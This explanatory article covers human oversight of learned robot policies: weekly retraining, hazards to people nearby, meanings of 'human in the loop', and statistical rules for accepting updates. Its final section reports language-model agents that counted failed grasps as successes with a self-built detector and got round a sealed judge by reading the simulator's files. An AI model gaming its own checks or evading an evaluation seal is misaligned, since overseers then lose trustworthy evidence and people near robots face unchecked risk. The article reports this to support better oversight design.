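# Human oversight of learned robot policies before and during operation near people

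## Learned robot policies and what an update changes

A learned policy is a trained model that turns what a robot senses, and often an instruction, into the robot's next movement commands. Such models now control parcel-sorting arms, household robots and humanoids, and their makers can retrain them while the robots are in service. Human oversight of learned policies means deciding which version may control a robot near people and under what conditions, then watching the robot while it runs and stopping or helping it when necessary. Robots have become much better at doing tasks on their own than at improving on their own. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, people still collect and review the training data, diagnose unfamiliar failures and make the final choice of which update to adopt.

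The older kind of robot software is a fixed program in which a programmer specifies the positions the arm will visit, the speed between them and the conditions for stopping, so an inspector can list in advance what the arm will do. John Keilman reported in the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026, in an article carried by Mint, that the industry calls welders and palletisers "deterministic" and humanoids that run on artificial intelligence "probabilistic". The second term can mislead, because many trained networks give the same output every time for exactly the same input. Their behaviour still can't be listed in advance, because a camera never delivers exactly the same image twice and nobody can list all the images it might deliver. People have to run a learned policy to find out what it does, and what they learn covers only the situations they tried.

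### Training a policy

A policy is a function a = π_θ(o, ℓ). Here o is the current observation (camera images, joint angles, force readings), ℓ is an instruction if there is one, a is the next motor command or a short sequence of commands, and θ is the neural network's numerical weights. Training adjusts θ.

The simplest way to do that is imitation. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. A person steers the arm by remote control through many good grasps, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the person's action in each recorded situation. Engineers call this behaviour cloning. The recordings cover only the positions the person steered the arm into. If the gripper drifts slightly off the object, into a position that no demonstration contains,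 the network may not produce a good action, and small errors accumulate. A common remedy is to let the robot run, have a person take over when it makes a mistake, and train on the corrections. An intervention (a person stopping, correcting or taking over a running robot) can therefore protect bystanders immediately and also change the policy later.

In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the grasp repeatedly, a reward scores each attempt (say, 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else), and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. On a physical robot, the score has to come from a person, a hand-written check, or a trained model that detects success. Luo and colleagues warn that even an automatic check of grasp success can miss mistakes it does not sense, and that training can then reinforce those mistakes and carry them onto hardware. A check on whether the box left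 the shelf does not measure how close the arm's elbow came to somebody's head.

A vision-language-action model also takes instructions in words. Developers take a network already trained to interpret images and text and train it further to output movements, so that one policy can respond to both the camera picture and an instruction such as "put the small box on the cart". Such models are attractive for their breadth. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes humanoids that use them as able to interpret goals and adapt to different situations, whereas earlier machines followed a preset program. This breadth also makes the policy harder to check, because its inputs now include every sentence a worker might say to the robot.

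Makers usually update a large policy by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new data, rather than retraining it from scratch. Learning a new task this way can make the policy worse at earlier ones, so makers often mix stored data from those earlier tasks into the new training.

### One weekly update in a warehouse

In an imaginary warehouse, fifty wheeled robots, each with one arm, move boxes between shelves and carts in aisles that people also use. A conventional program drives the wheels, and a learned policy does the grasping. The operator's engineers retrain the policy every week on the fleet's logs. Each robot also has an independent safety layer, meaning sensors, limits and stops that can halt or restrict the robot without relying on the learned policy. In this warehouse, the safety layer is a laser scanner that slows the robot when someone approaches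 and halts it when they come too close.

On Monday the logs show that the arms keep dropping boxes wrapped in glossy film. For each drop, the logs contain the camera images, joint angles, gripper force and commands sent. An engineer has to find the cause before deciding what to change. Luo and colleagues list four possible causes for their own failing arm. The policy may never produce the right recovery movement, which a person can then demonstrate. The robot's model of contact may wrongly classify a light touch as a firm hold, which new contact data can correct. The robot may have recovered from the same failure before without keeping what worked. Or the training procedure itself may keep selecting the wrong kind of repair.

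Suppose the engineer settles on the first explanation. A remote operator demonstrates some good grasps on glossy boxes, and the engineer combines them with the logged corrections and a sample of older data. An overnight training run produces a candidate policy, a new version that may not yet replace the one in use. After testing, somebody decides that the candidate is good enough to keep and build on, which is called acceptance. A separate decision, called release, lets it control physical robots under stated operating conditions, which cover the aisles, the loads, the speed and whether people are present. The robots load the new file on Friday night.

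After an update, a robot arm may see much the same image of a glossy box as it did a week earlier but move differently. The gripper now approaches from the side and squeezes harder, and the elbow swings further into the aisle to make room. Nobody requested the elbow movement. The policy learned it from demonstrations in which the remote operator happened to approach the boxes that way. A reviewer who compares the old and new versions finds two files of the same size with different numbers in them, and no line that describes the elbow movement. More data does not guarantee improvement, either. Luo and colleagues cite work in which data that robots gathered on their own often brought modest gains that levelled off, and sometimes made the policy worse.

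A robot's behaviour can change without retraining. Zhou and colleagues separate the learned weights, Θ, from the "harness", H, which is everything else the robot uses to perform a task, including prompts, memory, recovery routines and controller code. An update is any retained change to either that can alter the robot's behaviour. Raising a speed limit in a settings file, for example, may affect people near the robot more than a week of training does.

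The example contains two loops that run at very different speeds. In the execution loop, the robot senses, chooses an action and moves many times a second. In the learning loop, which takes a week, experience, corrections and labels change the policy. Each loop affects the other, because the updated policy chooses the robot's actions and Saturday's grasps go into the next Monday's logs.

### What can hurt people nearby

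A moving robot can strike a person, trap them against a shelf, or drop a load on them. Agility Robotics' Digit 5 humanoid lifts up to 22.7 kilograms and reaches up to 2.2 metres, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* (2026). A box that falls from that height lands at about 24 kilometres an hour. A robot that balances on two legs can also fall over, and Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms.

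An update can alter each of these risks by changing the arm's path, its speed near fixed surfaces, the firmness of its grip or how the robot keeps its balance. The traditional response to all of these risks is to cut the power. This suits fixed arms and wheeled vehicles, which then come to rest, but it can still cause harm. In *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023), an operator controlled a two-armed robot remotely from a station that used the same type of arm. The station had two emergency stops. One cut the power, so that mechanical brakes held every joint in place. The other, in software, held the arms still but let the crew move them by hand. Somebody pinned under an arm needs the second kind, because the brakes would keep them pinned. In the imaginary warehouse, a gripper that needs power to keep its grip would drop the box if the power were cut.

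A two-legged robot needs its motors to stand still, so cutting the power makes it fall. "If you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Keilman. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap": the safe state of a walking robot is a balanced standstill, which depends on the robot's own control policy, and there is not yet a certified way to reach it. Standards for balancing robots are still in preparation.

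Researchers have begun to treat the emergency stop as a manoeuvre that can fail. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a fallback controller keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a stable posture, but it works reliably only from certain states, called the "safe-stoppable envelope". A robot in the middle of a fast run or a sharp turn may be outside that envelope. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a choice between trying to stay upright and falling in a controlled way when the stop command is given. Its method achieved a 96.4 per cent stop success rate over about 180,000 unfamiliar starting states, all in simulation, on a model of the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. That is encouraging for research, but far below the reliability a person standing next to the robot would want from a stop button. A new walking policy may also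 take the robot outside the envelope more often than the old one did, even if the stop button and fallback controller are unchanged.

Some makers avoid the problem. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base so that the robot stays upright without active balancing. The imaginary warehouse robot has the same advantage.

### Exposure before and after acceptance

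People face these hazards during two periods. The first is the trials before anyone accepts an update, when a candidate policy with unknown faults moves real hardware. Those nearby are mostly engineers, operators and the people who put the boxes back on the shelf between attempts. They know that the robot may behave unexpectedly, but they work closer to it than anyone else. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), a round-up of incidents, describes a laboratory robot that was hanging from a hook while two technicians worked at a computer beside it. A few seconds after they entered a command, the robot began to flail its arms towards them. They turned it away and disconnected it before it did any damage.

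Work of this kind can cause serious injuries even with conventional machines, because a predictable program does not protect a person who is inside the machine when it starts. Infobae, citing witnesses at second hand, reports that a robot that moved aluminium parts at Tesla's factory in Austin pinned an engineer who was programming other robots and dug its claws into his back and arm. Somebody had forgotten to switch it off, and a colleague had to press the emergency stop. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises a US regulator's record of a 2019 case in which a worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door behind him. The arm then struck him and ruptured his intestine. Neither account mentions a learned policy.

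An updated policy exposes more people for longer after release than during a trial, and many of them don't know about the update. Suppose the new grasping policy makes a dangerous movement once in 5,000 robot-hours on average. The chance of seeing it at least once in a 40-hour trial is 1 − e^(−40/5000), or about 0.8 per cent. After release, fifty robots running the same weights all have the same fault, and if each works 100 hours a week, the movement will occur about once a week across the fleet.

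An operator who notices the fault can often return to an earlier version of the software easily. But Luo and colleagues point out that rolling back the software does not repair a damaged object, and Zhou and colleagues note that many physical interactions risk irreversible outcomes, including harm to people who share the workspace. A team can reasonably release software first and fix it later when the worst result is a crash, but not when the result could be a broken hand.

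### Robots near people in late 2026

Humanoids have a short commercial record, and much of it comes from robots working behind barriers. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) reports that Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in North American warehouses and factories since 2024, and that GXO, Schaeffler, Amazon and Toyota's Canadian plants are among those that have tested or deployed them. Keilman found Agility's robots at one auto-parts factory working inside a Plexiglas cage. Digit 5, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported in September, is meant to work without one. A separate safety controller makes the robot stop or sit down when someone gets too close. techAU gives the first half of 2027 for early access, so Digit 5's safety around people has not yet been tested in ordinary workplaces.

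Public venues have adopted robots faster. China Daily's *Robots wow travelers over weeklong holiday* (2026) describes robots that poured tea and played table tennis with visitors to a theme park in October. Yicai Global's *Humanoid Robots Move Beyond Demos to Take Photos, Brew Tea, Serve Guests* (2026) reports that humanoids worked among the crowds at a Shanghai trade fair in November. The people near the robots in these venues are untrained, and some are children.

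Most of the year's widely shared mishaps come from such settings. Early in 2026, a dancing humanoid at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, struck a table and sent chopsticks and condiments flying, but nobody was hurt. According to the company's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, staff had brought the robot closer to the table than usual at a guest's request, and the lack of space affected its movement. If that is right, the robot did what it always did, but people had moved it outside its operating conditions. Staff then had trouble stopping it. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, describes an employee holding the robot with one hand and searching her phone, apparently for the controls in its app, while two colleagues came to help.

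In June a Unitree G1 in a clown wig kicked a child in the stomach during a show at a tourist site in Xinjiang, in north-west China. The child escaped serious injury, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), and the mother complained that staff reacted slowly. The parents maintain that staff were operating the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, part of the Russian state broadcaster, though many viewers took it to be autonomous. In March another Unitree robot hit a boy in the face as it spun with its arms swinging at a show in Shaanxi, one of several incidents listed in Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026). Infobae describes what looks like the same incident as a choreography, which suggests the movements were scripted.

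Later cases are harder to classify. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) reports that at a Chinese demonstration in September, a humanoid kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He was unhurt but briefly without the remote. The same article describes a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, that made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it, but does not establish whether programming, contact sensors or a remote operator caused the movements. Infobae reports on a video of a humanoid hitting several workers, supposedly on its first day, but nobody has confirmed the robot's model or the location.

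A robot can also combine scripted and learned behavior, since a fixed dance may run on top of a learned controller that keeps the machine upright. None of these accounts links a movement to a recent policy update, so they are better evidence about distance, staffing and stop controls than about the risks of retraining.

Humanoid makers told Keilman in mid-2026 that they knew of no one whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. The reports from the following months contain no confirmed serious injury either. But these companies have robots to sell, and their statement covers only humanoids, while conventional arms have injured people badly. The statement also rests on few operating hours. Even if Digit's 65,000 hours passed without a serious injury, a rate as high as one in about 21,700 hours would still be consistent with that record at 95 per cent confidence. For a robot working twenty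 hours a day, that is one serious injury about every three years.

The machines are also becoming more powerful. On 22 October, Unitree's new H2-X robot fell during a side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou, and part of its leg came off. At a conference the same day, the company's founder, Wang Xingxing, said Unitree was developing an AI system to let humanoid robots improve themselves.

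## What "human in the loop" can mean for a robot

People use "human in the loop" to describe a remote operator who moves a robot's arm, a guard with a stop button, a worker who labels failed grasps, and a manager who signs off on new software. These people can prevent very different accidents. The term doesn't specify which loop the person is in, what they can do there, or whether they can do it in time.

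The weekly update in the imaginary warehouse involved a fast execution loop and a week-long learning loop. An improvement loop surrounds these two, and in it somebody diagnoses failures, chooses what to change in training and tests the result. The remote operator who demonstrated grasps on glossy boxes worked in the learning loop, while the engineer who decided that demonstrations would help more than new contact data worked in the improvement loop. Zhou and colleagues classify updates a little differently. The repair for glossy boxes is a "capability-level" update in their terms, because it changes what the robot uses at work, and a new test for judging all later repairs would be a "meta-level" update. An engineer in the improvement loop may make both kinds of update.

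A person in these loops may control the robot by supplying its movements, correct it by replacing an action selected by its policy, or label its attempts by recording whether they worked. The person may also be able to veto a step that would otherwise go ahead, approve a step that can't go ahead without approval, or stop the robot's movement.

One action can use several of these powers, which can make records misleading. Suppose a box starts to slip, and a remote operator takes over and places it on the cart. The operator has prevented an accident and supplied a training example. If the log also records this as a success for the policy, training will reinforce the grasp that slipped. Luo and colleagues therefore want records to show who was in control at each step and why control changed. They describe TORL-VLA, a robot-learning method that doesn't credit the policy's earlier actions for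 success after a takeover.

Release falls outside all three loops, each of which can repeat for weeks without anybody deciding whether a candidate policy may move a robot near people. The person who makes that decision doesn't move the arm or change the weights. If they refuse, training can continue while the robots keep using the previous policy. Zhou and colleagues also count permission for restricted trials as release, so a candidate may need a limited release, perhaps for one robot in a fenced aisle, to collect the evidence needed for acceptance.

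### Where the phrase comes from

In simulation, "human in the loop" describes a test with a live participant. For example, a pilot flies a simulated aircraft in real time while engineers study how pilot and aircraft behave together. The pilot is there as part of the test, not to keep anyone safe. In a "hardware in the loop" test, engineers connect a real component, such as the warehouse robot's arm controller, to a simulation of everything around it. The test may involve nobody except the person who starts it. Both phrases shorten to HIL, so "passed HIL testing" may mean only that a circuit board worked. In HIL-SERL, a robot-learning method described by Luo and colleagues, the H stands for "human". People correct the robot often when it begins to practise and less as it improves.

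In supervisory control, a term from research on remote manipulators and cockpit automation, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when necessary. The computer runs the fast loop between sensing and movement, while the person works in a slower loop around it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a current version of this outer loop, in which overseers monitor the system, assess risks against the goals of oversight, decide whether to intervene, and then watch the effects of their intervention. One person can fill several roles. For example, a radiologist who overrides a diagnostic system's answer is both its user and its overseer.

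Debates about weapons added a common scale of human involvement, which *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sets out in three categories. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do so without any human input. Human Rights Watch wants to ban fully autonomous weapons, including any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that it is effectively out of the loop. It quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supports such weapons but also writes that oversight by a mere "rubber stamp" would not be effective.

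In machine learning, the human in the loop supplies labels, feedback or corrections that change the model. A worker who marks last week's grasps as good or bad is in the loop in this sense but can't stop the robot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that the roles the term describes in aviation, weapons and machine learning now all fall to the ordinary user of a software agent, who has to prevent unintended harm, authorise important actions and supply training data while trying to get a job done. A warehouse worker who tells a robot to fetch a box, watches it and taps "wrong" on a tablet is in much the same position.

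### Who counts as being in the loop

Definitions differ most over whether the person must be able to achieve anything. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anybody involved in "a single, particular decision" that a person and an algorithm make together. This includes people whom others would place "on the loop" and a reviewer who approves everything unread. Although they call this definition misleading, the three American law professors chose it because lawmakers tend to think this way and the law often puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do their job there.

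Their example is an elevator. If its task is to travel to the requested floor, it has had no human in the loop since elevator operators disappeared. If the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop, although the machine is the same. A robot company can likewise define the task as one grasp, one shift or a year of updates, and truthfully claim a human in the loop as long as a person decides something within it.

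A narrow definition of the loop also excludes people who matter. Crootof and colleagues criticise the International Committee of the Red Cross for defining autonomous weapons only by the selection and attack of targets, because this leaves out the people who build and train systems that recommend targets. In the warehouse, a rule about who may stop the arm would not cover the remote operator whose demonstrations taught it to swing its elbow into the aisle.

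"Humans in the Loop" lists nine reasons for including a person, several of which have little to do with preventing mistakes. The person may be there to correct errors, to take over or shut the system down when it fails, to give reasons for a decision, or to protect the dignity of the people it affects. They may also serve as proof that somebody checked, slow the process down, preserve a job, help users deal with the machine, or carry the blame, a role that doesn't require a working stop button.

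*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) proposes a more precise test, based on what happens by default. A person is on the loop if the system reaches its decision without them but they can prevent, modify or override it. Their role is corrective, unlike that of a person whose contribution the decision needs. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, for example because they have fallen asleep. An update that needs their approval then doesn't load, but an arm they are only watching keeps moving.

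*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which concerns software agents, reserves "in the loop" for a person who approves every consequential action before it runs. If a robot arm chooses actions many times a second, a person could approve each pick but not each command. A person who watches the robot with a stop button is in the loop under Crootof and colleagues' definition, on the loop under the default test, and effectively out of the loop under Human Rights Watch's standard for weapons if the supervision is too weak to matter.

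### Leaving the improvement loop

Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, proposes that an AI agent run the improvement loop unattended. In each round, a language model acting as controller has other agents analyse failures and change the training, then measures the resulting policy, scores it against the best one so far and records the outcome. Yu calls the title an "operational" claim, meaning that the operator can leave because the software promotes a policy only when the evidence passes a set threshold, and because it can recover its records after a crash. Yu doesn't claim that the software chooses better policies than a person, and in the one comparison it chose a worse policy than somebody who simply kept the last version trained.

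All the experiments took place in simulation, so nobody stood near a robot while the operator was away. People still set the objective, which the software could not alter, and a person had to be at the equipment to collect demonstrations. In one campaign the operator stopped the run during round 27, before it had reached its target. For real robots, Yu asks for limits on hardware access, human approval points and independent safety interlocks, arguing that a controller and a statistical gate "are not safety certification". Somebody still has to decide whether to release a policy, even if the operator leaves the improvement loop.

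Zhou and colleagues offer a scale, from L0 to L5, for how far a robot improves without people. It measures only improvement, so a robot that works alone can still be at L0.

| Level | What the system changes and keeps by itself | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only changes that depend on people intervening or labelling | Not applicable |
| L1 | The policy or the software around it | On the same task |
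| L2 | Also the procedure that produces and judges updates | On the same task |
| L3 | The policy or the software around it | Across tasks |
| L4 | Also the procedure that produces and judges updates | Across tasks |
| L5 | As at L4, with independent evidence that each revised procedure produces better later improvements than the one before | Across tasks |

A task is new if it requires a different sequence of skills. Grasping a box from a higher shelf is the same task if the same skills are enough, but having to open a bin first makes it a new task.

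The warehouse robots are at L0 because people demonstrate the grasps and choose the repairs. They would stay at L0 even if they gathered all their own data, as long as a person chose which version to keep. Zhou and colleagues draw the line here to reserve the higher levels for autonomous improvement. They treat permission to operate as a separate safety decision, so a robot could reach L3 and still need a person to approve each new version before it ran near people. The level doesn't show who can stop the robot, either. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about cars. Level five on the industry's automation scale describes what the vehicle can do alone, but a person may still be in the loop if the law gives them reason to take the wheel.

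### Four versions of the warehouse robot

If the robot's elbow swings into the aisle after Friday's update, a useful test for each person in the loop is whether they could keep it from hitting somebody.

Suppose first that a remote operator drives the arm. The elbow enters the aisle only if the operator moves it there, so the operator can avoid hitting a picker if the cameras show the picker and the connection is fast enough. Recordings of the operator's driving also train the policy. The policy learned its elbow movement from such recordings, and an operator can't know to avoid teaching that movement again unless a colleague explains what the recordings are used for and that the elbow matters.

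In another arrangement, the policy drives the arm while a person watches on a screen and can press a stop button. If the elbow moves at one metre a second towards a picker 40 centimetres away, it hits them after 0.4 seconds. If the video arrives 0.2 seconds late and the watcher needs 0.7 seconds to notice and press the button, the stop command goes out half a second after the blow. Only the independent safety layer has a chance of preventing that first blow. The watcher can still prevent a second one or shorten the time the picker spends pinned against a shelf. If the button covers the whole fleet, the watcher can also stop the other 49 robots with the same fault. The watcher may have plenty of time to respond to a slower danger, such as an overloaded cart starting to lean.

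Handing control to a human is of little use if it happens too late. Crootof and colleagues report sixteen known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver in full control of the car but with almost no time to act.

In another version, the robots run alone and a safety engineer approves each update before it loads. The engineer has days to film the arm from the aisle, measure how far the elbow reaches, and find the new movement. The engineer can then refuse the update or release it only for aisles closed to people, which protects everyone near all fifty robots before any of them moves. After Friday night, however, the engineer can't stop an individual movement. The engineer also can't catch faults that testing didn't reveal, or changes that bypass the approval, such as a higher speed limit typed into a settings file.

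In the final case, a site manager takes the engineer's place, with the same deadline and the same right to refuse, but sees only a success rate. The candidate policy picks up 97 per cent of glossy boxes, and the old one managed 88. The manager can block a policy that grasps worse, but can't detect the dangerous elbow movement from the success rate, which would be 97 per cent with or without it.

Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to distinguish arrangements of this kind. Under trivial monitoring, the machine always produces its result without needing the person. In highly involved interaction, it can consult the person repeatedly, and each answer can affect the next question. A third arrangement, between these two, has a single human action at the end. The machine reduces a case x to one question, g(x), and the person's answer, h(g(x)), is the result. The manager's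 approval has this form, with x as the candidate policy, g(x) as its success rate and h as the manager's yes or no. If a safe candidate and a dangerous one have the same success rate, the manager cannot tell them apart, however careful or experienced the manager is.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is largely a formality unless reviewers have evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in and some way to change the result. The manager lacks only the evidence, but that alone makes the approval worthless as a check on the elbow. The manager could change that by refusing to sign until somebody measures the arm's clearance.

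Better evidence still wouldn't guarantee good decisions. Crootof and colleagues describe a computer system in Michigan that accused people of unemployment-benefit fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no person reviewed them, and 44 per cent were still wrong when someone did.

### Keeping or replacing the phrase

There are good reasons to keep the term "human in the loop". Engineers, lawyers and workers already know it, and a regulator can find a named person more easily than it can judge a whole system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses "in the loop" for approval checkpoints and "on the loop" for monitoring. It lists them beside batch review and AI-assisted oversight, and says that those who deploy agents should match the intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action. Using both terms also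 preserves the difference between a machine that waits for a person's approval and one that acts without it.

The argument for replacing the phrase "human in the loop" is that a company could use it for any of the four warehouse robots, and a picker in the aisle could not tell from it whether anybody could stop the elbow. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) objects to treating the phrase as a yes-or-no safeguard, because people who set a goal, approve a plan, watch a live stream or investigate an incident have different information and respond with different delays. The paper also points out that a system that asks only after it has done something irreversible is notifying the person, who no longer has any control over that action.

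The phrase is harmless as a label for a general subject. Where somebody's safety depends on the arrangement, its owner should have to write out a sentence that covers the loop, the power, the timing, the information and the authority:

> [In this loop, or at release], [this person] can [use this power] within [this time], based on [this information], and [does or does not need someone else's permission].

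A description of a human in the loop should state who has authority, because people can be wrong about who has it. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The helmsmen had transferred steering from one station to another without realising it, and the notice showing which station had control was too small for them to see.

The watcher's sentence would read, "In the execution loop, the watcher can send a stop command about 0.9 seconds after a danger appears, based on delayed video, without needing permission." The manager's would read, "At release, the site manager can refuse an update until Friday night, based on one grasp success rate, without needing permission." The remote operator needs two sentences, one for driving the arm and one for the recordings that will train the next policy.

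## Accepting an update: automated tests and human authority

A team can accept a candidate policy if it does the job better than the version it would replace, and software can often determine that by counting successes. Releasing the policy requires a person to judge whether a particular robot running it is safe enough among particular people. A 97 per cent success rate at picking up boxes is a good reason to keep the candidate and train the next policy from it, but the site manager can't use it to judge how the robot's elbow moves near people.

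Mistakes in the two decisions also have different consequences. If the engineers accept a bad candidate, they lose training time, and later candidates inherit its faults until somebody notices. If they release a bad candidate, the robot running it may break a picker's hand.

For the glossy boxes, an engineer or a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) first proposes new demonstrations. Training on these demonstrations produces a candidate policy, and a fenced robot tries the candidate and the current policy on the same boxes. If the candidate performs better, the team accepts it as the starting point for next week's training. Meanwhile, the safety engineer collects evidence the comparison does not provide, such as the arm's path and whether the laser scanner still stops the arm in time, and uses it to decide whether to release the candidate.

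### How large a gain has to be

Yu's system, AgenticRobotics, has an explicit acceptance rule. Suppose policy i succeeds in k_i of n_i trials. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each policy's record, which steadies the estimate when trials are few:

p̃_i = (k_i + 1) / (n_i + 2)

It then calculates a margin for luck, which statisticians call the Agresti–Caffo half-width:

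w = 1.96 × √[ p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/(n₁ + 2) + p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)/(n₂ + 2) ]

In about 95 per cent of comparisons, the measured difference lies within w of the true difference. The software promotes a candidate outright only if its gain is at least 1.5w. A candidate with a smaller gain goes to a second test, in which both policies face the same starting situations. If there is no gain, the software records stagnation and has to try a different kind of change.

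If an old policy succeeds in 55 of 100 trials and a new one in 63, the adjusted rates are 56/102 and 64/102, so w is about 13.5 points and the bar is about 20. The 8-point gain is well below the bar, and would reach it only if the same rates held over about 650 trials of each policy. At two minutes a trial, those 1,300 trials would take 43 hours on a physical robot.

The two scores come from Yu's own campaign, which trained a small vision-language-action model on ten simulated household tasks. The starting version had a reported score of 55 per cent, and in round 2 a blend of model weights scored 63 per cent. The software at the time required an 8-point gain and no second test, so it made the blend the champion. No later version beat that score, but the champion averaged 56.5 per cent when Yu measured it repeatedly over a total of 1,200 episodes. Most of the apparent gain was luck, which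 was likely because the search compared many scores. Yu calculated that the best of 27 scores, each from 100 episodes, overstates the true rate by 9.8 points on average.

The paper also lets an operator replace w with a fixed minimum difference. With the campaign's 8 points, this gives a bar of 12 points (1.5 × 8) instead of 20. The champion's 8-point gain would fail either test, but the fixed bar is more lenient. In simulated comparisons of two equally good policies, it wrongly promotes one of them 4.9 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent for the formula.

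### Checking the results more than once

Teams usually check the score, add trials and check again instead of stopping at 100, and each check is another chance for a policy that is no better to pass by luck. Yu simulated this with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired trials that compares how often only the new policy succeeded with how often only the old one did. When the new policy was no better, repeated checks up to 1,200 episodes still promoted it in 16.1 per cent of runs, although the nominal error rate was 5 per cent.

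A sequential test is designed to allow repeated checks. One kind works like a bet on the new policy. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and ignores every pair of trials in which both policies succeed or both fail. In the remaining pairs, the tester multiplies the stake by 1 + λ/2 if the new policy succeeded and by 1 − λ/2 if the old one did, where λ is a number between 0 and 2 chosen before each pair. If the policies are equally good, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The team can therefore check after every pair and promote the new policy when the stake reaches 20.

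Snyder and colleagues brought this approach to robot learning in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), where they sought tests that stop after close to the fewest possible trials. Yu's betting test is a special case of a method from their later work. Yu also tried a mixture test, which compares a range of possible differences with no difference.

| Rule | Wrong promotions when the policies are equal | Promotions when the new policy is 8 points better | Average episodes to a decision |
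|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of at least 1.5w, one check | 0.2% | Not reported | 100 |
| Gain of at least 12 points, one check | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| McNemar's test, repeated checks | 16.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Betting test | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Mixture test | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The sequential tests detect far more of the real improvements, but they need seven to nine times as many episodes. They also require each pair of episodes to be run under the same conditions. When Yu simulated conditions that favoured one policy, every test that counted episode by episode, including the betting test, promoted wrongly in 12 to 50 per cent of runs. On hardware, this could happen if the old policy ran on Monday and the new one on Thursday with a worn gripper. A team should alternate the two policies on the same robot, with the boxes in the same places. Outcomes will still vary by chance. In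 Yu's simulator, repeating episodes from identical starting states changed the outcome of 22 in 100.

A rule that rarely promotes the wrong policy may still be bad at finding the right one. Yu compared eight checkpoints (saved versions of a policy) from a single training run. On tasks not used for selection, the last checkpoint succeeded in 60.0 per cent of trials. The checkpoints chosen by the 12-point rule averaged 50.0 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent for the betting test and 54.4 per cent for random search. The checkpoints that did best on the selection tasks were not the best on the held-out tasks. This run improved steadily, which favours taking the last checkpoint. Yu expects the opposite result when a run gets worse towards the end.

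The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Its statistics are useful for comparing two policies, but it includes no hardware tests and so provides no evidence about robots near people.

### Keeping the test away from the improver

All these calculations assume that recorded successes are real. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to improve robots, mostly by writing control programs and saving useful routines for later tasks. In one simulated run, the agent had no outside judge, so it had to build its own success detector. It calibrated the detector on sixteen attempts, of which only three were failures, and in all three nothing had moved. The detector then classified 699 later attempts as successes, but 91 per cent of those had failed.

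The agent also used the detector to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp. It saved the detector's result in its memory as a fact, which carried the mistake into every later session. The run scored 4.6 per cent, while two runs with the same setup but without that detector scored 15.5 and 23.6 per cent.

This could happen without the agent trying to cheat. If the process that proposes changes also controls the success detector, it can keep any change the detector wrongly rewards, and better statistics won't fix that. An acceptance formula that relied on this detector would have counted about 636 failures as successes.

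An improver can also make a test too easy by choosing the situations in it. Wang, Li and colleagues had agents practise on a real two-armed robot and reset the scene themselves, usually until they had ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that streak, but only one of the resulting policies then succeeded in all ten scenes that a human operator set up, and two succeeded in only four. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, one agent had to turn the block by more than 90 degrees in only 10 of its 64 practice starts, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. A streak is also weak evidence because a policy that succeeds 70 per cent of the time will produce ten successes in a row after about 115 attempts on average.

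Wang, Li and colleagues used a sealed judge for their simulated tests. The agent submits a frozen policy, and a separate system runs it from starting positions the agent has never seen, ignoring any success the policy reports. Agents still found ways around the seal, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files, so somebody has to keep checking that the seal works.

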